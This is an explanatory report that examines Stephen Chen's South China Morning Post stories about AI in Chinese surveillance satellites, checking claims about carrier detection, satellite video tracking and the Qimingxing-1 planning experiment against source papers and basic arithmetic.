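# Stephen Chen's reporting on artificial intelligence in Chinese surveillance satellites

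## Stephen Chen's satellite stories and the technology they describe

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong that the Chinese technology group Alibaba bought in 2016. Chen has worked there since 2006 and writes mainly about research in mainland China, much of it military. Since late 2021 the SCMP has run a series of stories, several of them by Chen, about Chinese researchers who use artificial intelligence (AI) with imaging satellites to find ships, follow cars and aircraft in video from orbit, or choose what a satellite photographs. In the two best-known stories, Chen reported in May 2022 that a satellite had detected the US aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman off New York on its own, and in April 2023 that AI had directed a small satellite, Qimingxing-1, for 24 hours.

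The newspaper's feed lists fifty articles by Chen between late July 2025 and early April 2026, three of them with co-authors. Well over half are about weapons or other military technology, and the rest range from thorium reactors to a gold belt in Xinjiang and a railway in Laos. Many are based on a paper in a Chinese journal. Chen retells the paper in English, names the lead researcher, the institution and the journal, and adds context from current affairs. In September 2025, for instance, Chen wrote that AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. The article was based on a paper in *Electronics Optics & Control* by a team under Meng Hao, a senior engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute.

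The satellite stories follow the same method, which makes the evidence harder for readers to check. Papers of this kind are in CNKI, a Chinese subscription database, and the SCMP does not link to them. *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, a critique in the newsletter Pekingnology that names no reporter, raises this as one of its complaints about the newspaper's science coverage. Readers who have only the English article cannot easily tell which sentences come from the researchers and which from the newsroom.

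### From order to image

Most imaging satellites fly a few hundred kilometres up and circle the Earth in roughly an hour and a half. From that height, a satellite normally sees a straight, narrow strip of ground beneath it, so somebody has to decide where to point it. For Beijing-3, a one-tonne commercial satellite, the strip is 23 kilometres wide, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nimble Chinese satellite grabs hi-res images of US city in seconds* (December 2021).

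The process begins with an order to the satellite. A war or an earthquake may prompt the order, or an operator may want pictures of the same port for years. Chen (2023) wrote in *China scientists carry out ‘rule-breaking’ AI experiment in space* that most satellites needed such an assignment before they did anything. The next step is mission planning, which means choosing which targets the satellite images, when and at what angle, within its limits of time, movement, power and memory. Software on Earth, called a ground-based planner, usually draws up this schedule and sends the satellite its commands.

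Planning which targets to photograph is difficult because turning the camera towards one takes seconds, during which the satellite flies past others. With 30 candidate targets on a pass, there are 2³⁰ possible selections, about a billion, without counting different orders or angles. Cloud and the value of each target also affect the choice. According to the South China Morning Post, the Wuhan University researchers behind the Qimingxing-1 experiment argued that conventional programs might not finish the calculation in a reasonable time.

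The satellite then turns, takes the picture and stores it until it can reach a ground station. The data it sends down must be processed to produce a usable photograph. For Beijing-3, according to eoPortal, a reference site on Earth observation, computers separate out the image data, work out how the satellite was pointing and moving, correct the sensor's distortions, line up the colour bands and restore lost sharpness. An analyst or a program starts looking for things in the image only after these steps.

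Satellite imaging often takes days from order to delivery, according to Xinhua's *AI-powered Chinese private satellites set 1.5-hour orbital imaging record* (2026). The delay hardly matters for a wheat field, but a ship at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometres an hour, so after a day it could be anywhere within some 1,300 kilometres of its last known position.

### Where AI comes in

AI can take over work at either end of this chain. Once a picture exists, a program can find and locate objects of a given kind, a task called detection. The usual tool is a neural network trained on thousands of labelled images. It draws a box around each candidate ship and gives it a score, and the operator sets the minimum score for a candidate to count. With a lower minimum, the program misses fewer real ships but labels more waves and islets as ships.

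Tracking, which means following the same object across successive images or video frames, has its own difficulties. Jilin-1, a Chinese commercial satellite that can shoot video, has a resolution of about one metre. At that resolution, a car is a handful of pixels in a frame of more than ten million. Nearby cars look much the same, and the car eventually turns sharply or enters a tunnel. In *Chinese AI turns commercial satellite into a spy tracker*, from April 2022, the South China Morning Post reported on software that researchers from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had developed for this problem.

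AI can also plan the mission and choose the targets before any picture is taken. Mistakes at this stage are harder to repair. If a detector overlooks a ship, a person can still find it in the image, but if a planner never points the camera at the ship, there is no image to check.

Each of these programs can run on the satellite or on the ground. Engineers call it onboard processing when a satellite analyses its own images, so that it only needs to send down results or selected pieces. After the Qimingxing-1 story, Charles Clancy, a senior vice-president at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, told Fox News Digital that every major operator automates its satellites to some degree, sometimes with code in orbit and sometimes with code on the ground that sends instructions up. His remarks appear in MITRE's *Fox News: Wuhan University rule-breaking with AI-controlled satellite experiments*.

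The SCMP's stories cover both AI that runs on a satellite and AI that controls one from the ground, and a phrase like "AI-powered satellite" can mean either. In the Truman story, the software ran in orbit. With Qimingxing-1, a computer on the ground picked the targets, and the satellite carried out its commands much as it would have carried out a human operator's. Software on the ground has all the electricity it needs, and people can read its commands before they are sent, but it can respond to a new sighting only after the satellite has sent down the picture. Software in orbit could, at least in principle, spot a ship and turn the camera back to it on the same pass.

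### Computing in orbit

The main reason to put the computer on the satellite is the volume of data. The South China Morning Post reported that in a test over San Francisco Bay, Beijing-3 scanned 3,800 square kilometres in 42 seconds at 50 centimetres per pixel. That is about 15 billion pixels, or 30 gigabytes uncompressed at two bytes per pixel. According to the same article, the satellite's platform has one terabyte of storage and a link of one gigabyte per second. Transmitting a full terabyte would therefore take about 17 minutes, but a satellite 500 kilometres up stays above any one station's horizon for less than 12. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, ample for an aircraft carrier, would take only two megabytes, one fifteen-thousandth of the full scene, and the ship's coordinates alone would fit in a text message.

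Processing data in orbit also saves time. In *Chinese smart satellite tracks US aircraft carrier in real time, researchers say*, Chen wrote that the Chinese military previously had to sift raw data on the ground to learn about US naval drills, and usually had its answer only after the drill was over. Commercial operators make the same argument. In 2023 Zhang Tong, another SCMP reporter, quoted the developer of a satellite called WonderJourney-1A, whose onboard processor was meant to remove the need to send data to a control centre "for analysis and instructions". Chang Wujun of the satellite maker MinoSpace told Xinhua in July 2026 that the company now uses AI in orbit to identify targets, flag anomalies and decide what to send first. This claim comes from the manufacturer, but nothing in it is technically surprising by now.

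By 2026 the idea had grown from single satellites to networks. China Daily's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) presents China's Three-Body computing constellation, a group of satellites that carries AI models, as a way to relieve the strain that satellite data puts on ground-based processing. According to Ling's *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit* (2026), the Chinese projects aim to process data where satellites collect it, whereas SpaceX hopes to use computers in orbit to escape the limits on computing on Earth.

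Computers are hard to run in orbit, however. Electricity comes from solar panels, and a satellite in low orbit can spend about a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. A single AI chip of the kind used in data centres can draw 700 watts or more, which would use much or all of a small satellite's power. With no air to carry heat away, the satellite has to shed it through radiator panels, which add weight and raise the launch cost. Charged particles also flip bits in memory, which can corrupt a result or crash the processor. Over the years they wear out the chips, which can't practically be replaced in orbit. Engineers can buy radiation-hardened chips, which are expensive and well behind the best commercial ones, or fly ordinary chips with spare copies and constant error checks.

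Designers therefore shrink the software by pruning the neural network and storing each of its numbers in, say, 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts the memory it needs to a quarter but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Software in orbit also receives images before the ground corrections that eoPortal describes, so it must work with rougher images or use scarce power to clean them up.

Satellites have run modest forms of AI for some time. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in September 2020, carried a chip that used about a watt of power and discarded cloudy images before transmission. The South China Morning Post's 2023 article on Qimingxing-1 credited Chinese scientists with pioneering AI in orbit in 2021. They may have been early in using it to look for warships, but others had already run AI on a satellite.

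### The stories

The series has five core stories. The three most recent carry Chen's byline. Chen may not have written the first two, so this report attributes them to the newspaper.

The Beijing-3 story is mainly about a test of the satellite's camera over San Francisco, with AI as a secondary feature. In the researchers' trials, the satellite took sharp pictures while turning at up to 10 degrees per second, whereas most satellites must hold still. The researchers also said that the satellite, which is equipped with AI, could plan its own schedule, monitor up to 500 areas and make nearly 100 revisits a day. Revisit time is the interval before a satellite, or a group of them, can image the same place again. The 100 revisits must be a total over all the areas, not a return to one spot every quarter of an hour, because a satellite at 500 kilometres completes about 15 orbits a day and few of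 them pass near any given place.

The Truman story, four months later, drew on a paper in the same journal with the same lead author, Yang Fang of the Beijing manufacturer DFH Satellite. The events in the two stories were a day apart, San Francisco on 16 June 2021 and the carrier on 17 June. The Truman story is the only one of the five in which AI reportedly ran on the satellite during the event.

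Unlike the earlier stories, the latest concerns radar. Chen had explained in October 2025 that radar is used because optical cameras fail at night and under cloud. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from a moving platform, works in both conditions. Chen reported in *3 satellites to track all?* that Ludi Tance 4-01, a radar satellite 35,800 kilometres up, had followed an oil tanker in the South China Sea. The South China Morning Post led its weekly selection of 17 April 2026, *China’s 3-satellite surveillance network, Hong Kong’s inflation surge* (2026), with the story.

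At that height a satellite takes a day to orbit the Earth, so it stays over one side of the planet. Its *Satellite* entry in the database of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, gives a launch date of 12 August 2023, a figure-eight path over the ground centred on 89.5 degrees east, and a resolution of 20 metres. At that resolution, a 340-metre tanker is about 17 pixels long. Chen describes the method that picks moving ships out of the sea clutter as an algorithm and does not call it AI, so the story is relevant here more for what the satellite watches than for how the software works.

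| Story | Reported by | Source paper, as the SCMP identifies it | Where the AI ran | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-3, December 2021 | South China Morning Post | Yang Fang and colleagues, DFH Satellite, *Spacecraft Engineering*, December 2021 | On the satellite, by the researchers' account | Sharp imaging while the satellite turned; not the AI itself |
| Jilin-1 video, April 2022 | South China Morning Post | Lin Cunbao and colleagues, PLA Space Engineering University, *Fire Control and Command Control*, March 2022 | Apparently on the ground; the researchers said satellites already in orbit could take the software | Tracking of cars and aircraft in satellite video |
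| USS Harry S. Truman, May 2022 | Chen | Yang Fang and colleagues, DFH Satellite, *Spacecraft Engineering*, April 2022 | On the satellite | Detection of the carrier during an exercise |
| Qimingxing-1, April 2023 | Chen | Wang Mi and colleagues, Wuhan University, *Geomatics and Information Science of Wuhan University*, April 2023 | On the ground | Choice of targets for 24 hours without human orders |
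| Ludi Tance 4-01, April 2026 | Chen | Hu Yuxin and colleagues, Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Journal of Radars* | Unclear; Chen describes an algorithm, not AI | Tracking of ships in radar images from high orbit |

Kong (2026) has also covered this subject for the SCMP. *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting*, published in May 2026, describes a newer kind of system that its developers call a "brain plus tool army". They say it shortens the analysis and gets past obstacles without human help.

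## Reports of satellites detecting and tracking targets

The Jilin-1 story is the easiest of these reports to examine because its lead researcher, Lin Cunbao, has co-written publicly available papers on the same problem. Lin's team at the PLA's Space Engineering University in Beijing ran tracking software on Jilin-1 video of cars and aircraft. According to the South China Morning Post, the software located these targets with 95 per cent precision and had a success rate nearly seven times that of existing technology.

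In tracking, precision usually means the share of frames in which the estimated position is close enough to the true one, so it depends on how much error is allowed. Researchers working with ordinary video often allow 20 pixels. In Jilin-1 video, that would be about 20 metres, enough to confuse a car with the one behind it.

The factor of seven is less impressive than it seems, because the "existing technology" was apparently the team's own starting point and not the best rival program. The EurAsian Times' *Shadowing F-22 Raptor*, a retelling with more technical detail, gives a success rate of about 14 per cent for the older algorithm before Lin's team improved it, and 95 per cent is 6.8 times that. *Anti-occlusion Target Tracking Algorithm Based on Satellite Video* describes another tracker that had reached 76.2 per cent, also on Jilin-1 video with hidden targets. The tests probably used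 different clips, so the two trackers can't be ranked, but if the clips were equally hard, Lin's lead would be about 19 percentage points.

### Following a car through a tunnel

Lin co-wrote *Object Tracking in Satellite Videos Based on Correlation Filter with Multi-Feature Fusion* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2022) and *Feature-fusion and anti-occlusion based target tracking method for satellite videos*. Both papers start from a method called a kernelised correlation filter. The paper behind the news story may differ in detail, but press descriptions of it fit this approach.

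A person or a detector first marks the target in one frame. The program then learns a filter from that patch of the image that responds strongly to anything that looks like the target. In the next frame, the program applies the filter around the last known position, takes the point of strongest response as the new position, and updates the filter to match the target's latest appearance.

That last adjustment causes errors when a car goes under a bridge. The strongest response then comes from part of the bridge, so the program adjusts its template to match, and after a few frames it is following the bridge. The *Feature-fusion* paper addresses this by checking how reliable each response is. A visible car produces one sharp peak, while a hidden car produces a low, uneven response, and the program changes its template according to the quality of the peak.

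For as long as the car is hidden, the program relies on a Kalman filter, a standard technique that keeps a running estimate of an object's position and velocity. In its simplest form, the predicted position is the last position plus velocity multiplied by the time elapsed, with a margin of error that grows at every frame without a sighting. Once the car is visible again, the program corrects itself:

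new estimate = prediction + K × (measured position − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1, and the less certain the prediction has become, the closer K is to 1.

A car that enters a tunnel at 54 kilometres an hour, for example, is travelling 15 metres a second. The EurAsian Times gives a typical rate of 15 frames a second for satellite video, so the car moves one metre, or about one pixel, per frame. After four seconds, the program predicts that the car is 60 pixels further along the road and searches there. If the driver has stopped or turned off inside the tunnel, the prediction is wrong, and the program may start tracking a different car.

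None of this required Lin's team to run anything in orbit. The researchers said that the software "could be uploaded" to processors on some satellites already flying. This is plausible, since *High-performance On-orbit Intelligent Computing and Real-time Services for Remote Sensing Satellites* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a review from the same university, mentions two Jilin-1 satellites that can take new algorithms after launch. But Asia Times went too far when it attributed the 95 per cent to an "AI upgrade" of the satellite, because the researchers had only said that an upload was possible.

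The military interest is clear from the authors' employer and their journal, *Fire Control and Command Control*, which China's state-owned defence industry runs. The South China Morning Post paraphrases the team as saying that commercial satellites could become "spy platforms". The F-22 stealth fighter in the article comes from a separate source, a clip released in 2020 in which some military experts thought they recognised the aircraft.

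### Beijing-3 and the aircraft carrier

Yang Fang's team at DFH Satellite did use a satellite in orbit, Beijing-3, which China launched on 11 June 2021. It scanned San Francisco five days later. *Ground Preprocessing Technical Innovation of BJ-3A/B Satellites* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by engineers at the company that operates the satellite, supports the claims about its camera. It gives the same half-metre resolution and describes how they process images taken while the satellite turns.

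The claims about the satellite's AI have much less support. The South China Morning Post reported that, besides planning its own schedule, the satellite could detect "certain targets" and send pictures of them to the ground, but the newspaper described no trial of this and gave no error rate. The article opened with the researchers' claim that the images would show a military vehicle on a street and what type of weapon it might carry. At 50 centimetres per pixel, a seven-metre vehicle is 14 pixels long and most gun barrels are thinner than one pixel, so the claim about weapons is optimistic. Qi Yimin, a sales manager at DFH Satellite whose paper in the same journal the newspaper also drew on, said that most Chinese satellite imaging products went to government or military users.

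Chen wrote that the following day, 17 June, the satellite "automatically detected" the carrier USS Harry S. Truman on its way to an exercise off Long Island and sent the ship's precise coordinates to Beijing. The satellite obtained a sharp image of the ship through gaps in the cloud. According to the researchers, the software could analyse more than 200 frames a second and needed about 3 per cent of the usual computation. The team ran a second test in Australia.

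US Navy records confirm the exercise but not its location. Schultz (2021), in *Advanced Warfare Training Brings Carrier Strike Group Together*, published a photograph of the Truman's strike group in a simulated strait transit on 17 June, with the location "Atlantic Ocean". The photographer's entry in the US military's image library, Higgins (2021), *USS Harry S. Truman (CVN 75) transits the Atlantic Ocean*, is no more specific. That entry went online on 18 June, so anybody could have known about the exercise within a day. The coordinates could only have come from a sensor or an informant, and neither record contains any to compare them with.

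Chen's account of the drill also seems to conflate a single day with a longer exercise. Chen described a live-fire exercise "that day" with seven warships. According to Schultz, seven units took part in live-fire events during a three-week exercise, and the Navy's account does not date the firing to 17 June.

Chen did not name the satellite. Beijing-3 is the obvious candidate because the lead author, manufacturer and journal are the same and the dates are one day apart. Its orbit also fits. If Beijing-3 was directly over San Francisco on 16 June at its altitude of 500 kilometres, then 13 orbits later, on the morning of 17 June in New York, it passed within about 300 kilometres of the waters off Long Island and could have photographed them by tilting. The identification remains an inference, since DFH Satellite builds other satellites and many of them pass New York.

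If the satellite was Beijing-3, the carrier was easy to detect once it was in the picture, because a ship some 330 metres long is about 660 pixels long at half-metre resolution. Pointing the camera at the right piece of ocean is much harder, and a successful detection does not show whether the operators already knew roughly where to look.

Chen reported that the researchers were open about military uses, writing that Beijing could detect and "live stream" military activities on the other side of the planet and that the satellite could identify a wide range of tactical or strategic targets. Chen also drew a contrast with the slow methods the Chinese military had used before, but he did not attribute it to the researchers, and it may be his own.

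Chen's article also quoted a concern that the AI is a "black box". A neural network holds millions of numbers that engineers can't read as a rule for recognising a carrier. They can count its mistakes on test images but can't list in advance the conditions in which it will fail. Onboard processing makes this worse if the satellite sends down only what the network has picked out, because nobody on the ground sees the images in which it missed a ship.

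### How often ship detectors are wrong

To measure a detector's error rate, researchers have to run it on many images in which people have already marked the ships; a single detection is not enough. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) did this in *On-Board Ship Detection in Micro-Nano Satellite Based on Deep Learning*, two years before the carrier test. Three of the four researchers were at Beihang University in Beijing and the fourth was at DFH Satellite.

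The researchers collected 95 Google Earth images with one-metre resolution, trained a neural network on 65 of them and tested it on the other 30, which contained 435 ships. The program cuts each image into overlapping squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, proposes areas that might hold a ship, scores them and merges those that overlap. Recall was 95.9 per cent and precision 80.5 per cent, so for every 100 real ships the program found about 96 and raised about 23 false alarms.

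When the team set the program to merge fewer boxes, recall rose to 99.3 per cent but precision fell to 50.2 per cent, so nearly half the boxes were wrong. They kept the first setting and noted that a satellite with a better link could send more candidates. The test images averaged more than 14 ships each. Most of the open Atlantic has no ships, and there the detector could easily produce more false alarms than correct detections.

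This was a demonstration on the ground, with an image simulator in place of the camera. The processor, a $599 board weighing 85 grams, drew at most 15 watts. In one example, it reduced a 90.6-megabyte image to 810 kilobytes of ship pictures and coordinates. But it was slow, taking 1.25 seconds to process a square of about a million pixels. At that rate, the San Francisco scan, at some 15 billion pixels, would have taken more than five hours.

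At Yang's 200 frames a second, the same scan would take a little over a minute if each frame were that large, which is 250 times faster than the 2019 board. With frames of 256 by 256 pixels, it would be about 16 times faster. Better chips and more efficient software could fairly easily explain a 16-fold improvement, but a 250-fold improvement would be remarkable for a satellite in 2021.

*On-orbit Moving Target Detection Method Based on Dual Images*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, describes a later experiment with Taijing-IV 01, a satellite China launched in February 2022. Its camera is designed to detect movement. Two separate strips of the sensor photograph the same ground one second apart. The software subtracts one image from the other, marks whatever has changed, and runs a neural network only on the squares of the image that contain a change. In a test scene of 100 squares, the network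 examined about a third.

In images taken near the Port of Los Angeles in August 2022, the software found a vessel moving at about 16 metres a second on a heading of 312 degrees. At two metres per pixel, the vessel shifted eight pixels between the images. A freighter at 10 knots would shift fewer than three, which is much easier to lose in small misalignments. Li and colleagues presented the vessel as a result of processing in orbit, but they tested the software on a development board of the kind engineers use on the ground. They checked the vessel's speed only against the normal speed of a speedboat.

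Wang, Guo and colleagues went further in *On-orbit processing technology and verification of Luojia-3 01 satellite* (2024), reporting that their satellite had extracted stationary and moving targets in orbit in real time. Lead author Wang Mi also led the Qimingxing-1 experiment. By 2024, then, Chinese researchers had described target detection in orbit in their own journals, naming themselves and the satellite. That makes the carrier detection easier to believe, although it can't confirm what happened on 17 June 2021.

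In the newest reports, finding a ship is only one step in a longer process. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) describes a "brain plus tool army", in which a large language model plans the work and passes it to specialised programs. A picture from the *Journal of Space Engineering University* shows the system flagging ship activity in images of a port. The picture illustrates the system's purpose but doesn't show how often the system is right.

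### What tracking in real time would take

In Chen's text the satellite detects the carrier, while in the headline it tracks the carrier "in real time". From 500 kilometres up, a camera that can tilt 45 degrees forward or back can keep a ship directly on the satellite's path in view for roughly two and a half minutes. The camera can see a point about 520 kilometres ahead of the satellite or behind it, and the satellite covers those 1,040 kilometres of ground at about 7 kilometres a second. A ship at 30 knots moves 2.3 kilometres in that time.

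Within those minutes, the alert can fairly be called "real time" if the satellite can get a message home. When the satellite is off New York, it is far below the horizon of any ground station in China, so it needs a relay. The Space Engineering University review by Wang and colleagues describes Chinese radar satellites, the Chaohu-1 series, that identify targets while in orbit and report them through the Beidou navigation system.

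The satellite then moves out of view. If the next pass comes 12 hours later, the ship may be anywhere within about 670 kilometres of its last position, an area of 1.4 million square kilometres. Beijing-3 would need nearly 60 side-by-side, 23-kilometre-wide strips to cover that area, and the ship would keep moving in the meantime.

A satellite in this orbit comes within range of a given spot near New York about once a day on average, including night passes, when an ordinary camera is useless. Keeping a ship in continuous view would take nearly 600 perfectly spaced satellites. "Live streaming" a naval exercise from low orbit would require a fleet of about that size.

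Satellites can track a ship with gaps between images, however. If they image it every half hour, a ship travelling at 30 knots can move at most 28 kilometres between images, and an analyst can usually find it again. That would take about 50 evenly spaced satellites, with radar for nights and cloudy days. China could field that many, since the Jilin-1 constellation was planned at 138 satellites, according to The EurAsian Times, but imaging satellites tend to cross a given place at similar times of day rather than at even intervals.

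Analysts can also combine sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, uses AI to analyse a mix of Western and Chinese data, tracking naval movements and cataloguing activity at US bases in the Middle East. Flight records or shipping signals can narrow the search before analysts order a satellite image.

The newspaper has used "track" loosely in other stories too. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese team says it can track US warships* describes a method for recognising a ship by its wake in free, low-resolution images. A carrier may be smaller than one pixel in those images, but its wake can stretch for tens of kilometres. The team, led by Hong Jun of the Dalian Naval Academy, said it had found a US carrier, a cruiser and a destroyer this way. The article does include the researchers' warnings that the method needs testing on much more real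 data, that strong wind and waves affect the results, and that the method may fail above 20 knots, a speed carriers can easily exceed.

### A tanker from 35,800 kilometres

The other way to keep a ship in view is to watch from a much higher orbit. Ludi Tance 4-01 always stays on the same side of the Earth, so the two-and-a-half-minute limit does not apply to it. But a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so from 35,800 kilometres it is some 26 million times fainter than from 500 kilometres with the same equipment. The satellite therefore has to add up echoes over a long time to get a usable image, and a moving ship smears into the sea around it. At 15 knots, a tanker travels about 460 metres in a minute, which is 23 pixels at the satellite's 20-metre resolution.

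Hu Yuxin's team divided the data into short spans and processed each one separately. Spans that are too long blur the ship, while spans that are too short lose its echo among the waves, so the researchers looked for the best length in between. As Chen describes it, this is conventional signal processing and does not require a neural network.

The team tracked the Towa Maru, a Japanese-flagged tanker about as long as an aircraft carrier, with a position error of about 3 kilometres, and four unnamed ships with errors as low as 1.6 kilometres. Hu acknowledged that the errors were slightly larger than in simulations and attributed this mainly to the atmosphere and uncertainty about the satellite's orbit. China released the images without dates, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them with the position the tanker was broadcasting. A carrier that expects to be watched may also be harder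 to track than a loaded tanker, because it doesn't have to hold a steady course at moderate speed as the tanker does.

In the passages Chen quotes, Hu's team describes searching for and continuously observing moving ships "in key maritime zones" but does not mention US fleets. Chen added that three such satellites could watch high-value targets, including US naval fleets, worldwide and around the clock. Three satellites could see nearly all of the globe outside the polar regions, but by the researchers' figures one imaging session covers an area hundreds to thousands of kilometres across, so operators would still have to choose where to look.

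Chen also wrote, without attributing the claim to the researchers, that the system could give coordinates accurate enough for anti-ship missile strikes when combined with other surveillance data. The other data would have to supply much of that accuracy, because an error of 3 kilometres is about nine times the length of the ship, and a carrier at 30 knots covers that distance in just over three minutes.

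## The report that AI directed a satellite for 24 hours

In April 2023 Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that a team at Wuhan University had let an AI on the ground direct the small satellite Qimingxing-1 for 24 hours without any human order, assignment or intervention. The AI picked a few places on Earth and commanded the satellite to photograph them. Patna, in India, was one of the targets, and Osaka, in Japan, ranked high on the list. The team, led by Wang Mi, suggested that an AI-controlled satellite could alert selected users, including the military and national security agencies, when it detected unusual objects or activity.

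The headline's "rule-breaking" comes from the researchers, who wrote that their approach "breaks the existing rules in mission planning". They apparently meant the rule that a satellite takes a picture only when somebody orders one. Nothing in the article suggests that the program disobeyed an instruction.

Qimingxing-1, the satellite in the report, is a modest one that Wuhan University wanted for teaching and research, with uses such as analysing water pollution by day and city lights by night. More than 50 students helped to design, develop and test it, according to the university's *Successful launch of China's first "student-made" remote sensing satellite* (2022). The project grew out of a 2019 thesis defence at which a student said that many new ideas came to nothing for lack of data. The satellite weighs 19.2 kilograms, measures 40 by 30 by 40 centimetres and flies 536 kilometres up.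 Its camera photographs a strip 107 kilometres wide at a resolution of 21 metres, so one of its pixels covers as much ground as about 1,800 pixels from Beijing-3.

### What the researchers wrote

Stephen Chen did not give the paper's title, but it appears to be *Semantic Description Driven Autonomous Mission Planning Method for QMX-1* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023), which matches his report on the satellite, the journal and Wang's name. The third author is Chen Junbo, not the journalist. Stephen Chen dated the paper 3 April, but it appeared in the journal's eighth issue of the year, presumably after being released online.

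Wu Qianyu and the two co-authors write in their abstract that Qimingxing-1 wastes its capacity when no user has ordered a picture. They first analysed the features of possible targets and the kind of satellite data each one requires, and compiled the results into a worldwide database. They then built a planning model that selects high-value targets from the database. They checked the method on Qimingxing-1 and concluded that the method was feasible.

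| Point | South China Morning Post | Abstract by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To see what the AI would do of its own accord; also to stop satellites flying "idly" | To use the satellite when no user has placed an order |
| Program | An AI with a text library similar to ChatGPT's training text | A planning model and a database of targets; no mention of AI |
| Extent of control | "Full control" of the satellite | Mission planning |
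| Test | 24 hours without human intervention | A feasibility check on Qimingxing-1; no duration |
| Places | Patna and Osaka | None |
| Users | Could include the military and national security agencies | Future real-time services from groups of satellites; no mention of the military |

The 24 hours, the two cities, the text library and the alerts to the military come only from Chen's article. Their absence from the abstract is not evidence that Chen made them up, because an abstract leaves out most of a nine-page paper.

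In the Chinese abstract, Wu and colleagues call the test a "scheme verification" based on Qimingxing-1. The phrase could describe a day of real photographs or a schedule that the team calculated for the satellite but never sent to it. Only Chen states clearly that the satellite received commands and acted on them.

Translation may partly explain the difference over the aim. The Chinese word for "autonomous" in the paper's title, *zizhu*, can describe a machine that runs without an operator or a person who acts on their own initiative. "Autonomous planning when there are no orders" is close to "what the AI would do of its own accord", but the English phrase suggests a curiosity about the machine's wishes that is absent from the abstract. Further down in his article, Chen also reported the practical aim. The researchers said that China had more than 260 remote-sensing satellites, many of them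 collecting data of little value, and that it urgently needed to get more out of such expensive machines.

The claim of "full control" is harder to defend. The South China Morning Post reported in its subheading that the researchers had given the technology full control and "set it free for 24 hours". Controlling a satellite includes choosing its targets, turning it towards them, managing its power and keeping it in the right orbit, but the article only describes the AI choosing targets. Gizmodo described the story more narrowly, as AI control of the satellite's camera.

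A program on the ground also cannot steer a satellite continuously. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) reports that a typical spacecraft in low orbit has about five ten-minute contacts with the ground a day. If Qimingxing-1 had a similar number, it spent most of the 24 hours working through a list of commands already on board, as satellites ordinarily do, although no customer had asked for these pictures.

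The comparison with ChatGPT probably refers to the database. Chen wrote that the team had built an enormous library of text from around the globe, similar to the text used to train language models, and added that the AI could not chat. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word, whereas a planner can look up a place in a database. The entry might record that the place is a port, where it is, how quickly it changes and which kind of image is useful. Wu and colleagues may have used language software to compile their descriptions, but their abstract doesn't mention training a model or the "growing understanding" of human activities that Chen attributed to the AI.

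### How a planner chooses its targets

The abstract omits how the program scores a target, but the general method is old and fairly simple. In an invented example, a satellite is about to pass three targets, and its operators have given each one a value. The planner multiplies each value by the forecast chance of a clear sky to get the expected value of an attempt.

| Target | Value | Chance of clear sky | Expected value |
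|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| B | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| C | 4 | 100% | 4.0 |

The satellite cannot turn quickly enough to photograph both A and B. If x is 1 for a target in the plan and 0 for a target left out, the planner has to make this sum as large as possible:

3.0 × x(A) + 5.4 × x(B) + 4.0 × x(C), where x(A) + x(B) ≤ 1

B and C together score 9.4, while A and C score 7, so the planner skips A, the target its operators value most. The choice follows from the forecast and the values that people set, though it might puzzle someone who saw only the finished list. The planner would switch to A and C if the operators raised the value of A above 18, or if the chance of a clear sky over A rose above 54 per cent.

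Chen listed the same factors for the Wuhan planner: cloud cover, the value of each target, camera angles and the limits of the satellite's mobility. The last two determine when photographing one target prevents the satellite from photographing another.

*Survey on Intelligent Methods for Large-scale Remote Sensing Satellite Scheduling* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways to search for the best plan into three families. Exact algorithms search until they can prove that no better plan exists. Metaheuristics start from a passable plan and keep changing it, which is usually faster but doesn't prove that the final plan is the best. Machine-learning methods train a program on many example problems so that it can propose a plan quickly. A journalist could fairly call any of these AI, although only the machine-learning methods learn from examples. Wu and colleagues don't specify in the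 abstract which kind they used.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that the planning may have been beyond conventional software. Du and colleagues judge that models with explicitly written constraints suit small and medium-sized problems, while neural networks suit large ones, meaning constellations of thousands or even tens of thousands of satellites. Planning for a single satellite is at the easier end of that range, even with a long list of targets.

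### Patna and Osaka

Chen described a military connection for each city. Patna is home to the Bihar Regiment, the Indian Army unit that met Chinese troops in a deadly clash in the Galwan Valley in 2020, and Osaka occasionally hosts US Navy vessels. Just before describing these connections, Chen wrote that "no explanation was given" for the choice of cities. He attributed neither connection to the researchers, so both look like background added by the newsroom.

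The camera's resolution of 21 metres per pixel makes a military purpose unlikely, at least for this satellite. An aircraft carrier would be about 16 pixels long. A destroyer would be about seven pixels long and one wide, so an analyst might notice a large ship at a pier in Osaka but couldn't tell whose it was. In Patna, a barracks block would cover a few pixels, and soldiers and vehicles would be invisible. The Galwan Valley is also about 1,200 kilometres from Patna, and the regiment's battalions serve in many parts of India.

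The planner may have chosen Patna and Osaka for more ordinary reasons. Both are big cities beside water, Patna on the Ganges and Osaka on a bay, and Wuhan University had named water pollution as one of the subjects its camera could study. Or both may have had clear skies that day. These explanations are guesses too, but a planner that favoured large cities or rivers would have had as much reason to choose the two cities as one that favoured army bases.

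The scores in the database would show whether the interest in military sites came from the researchers. If they gave those sites high values, the planner would have looked for them. Gizmodo wrote that the AI chose its targets for reasons that "eluded the researchers", which goes beyond Chen's report. The researchers built both the database and the planning model, so they could presumably look up why a city ranked high, whether or not they published the answer.

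### Earlier and later autonomous satellites

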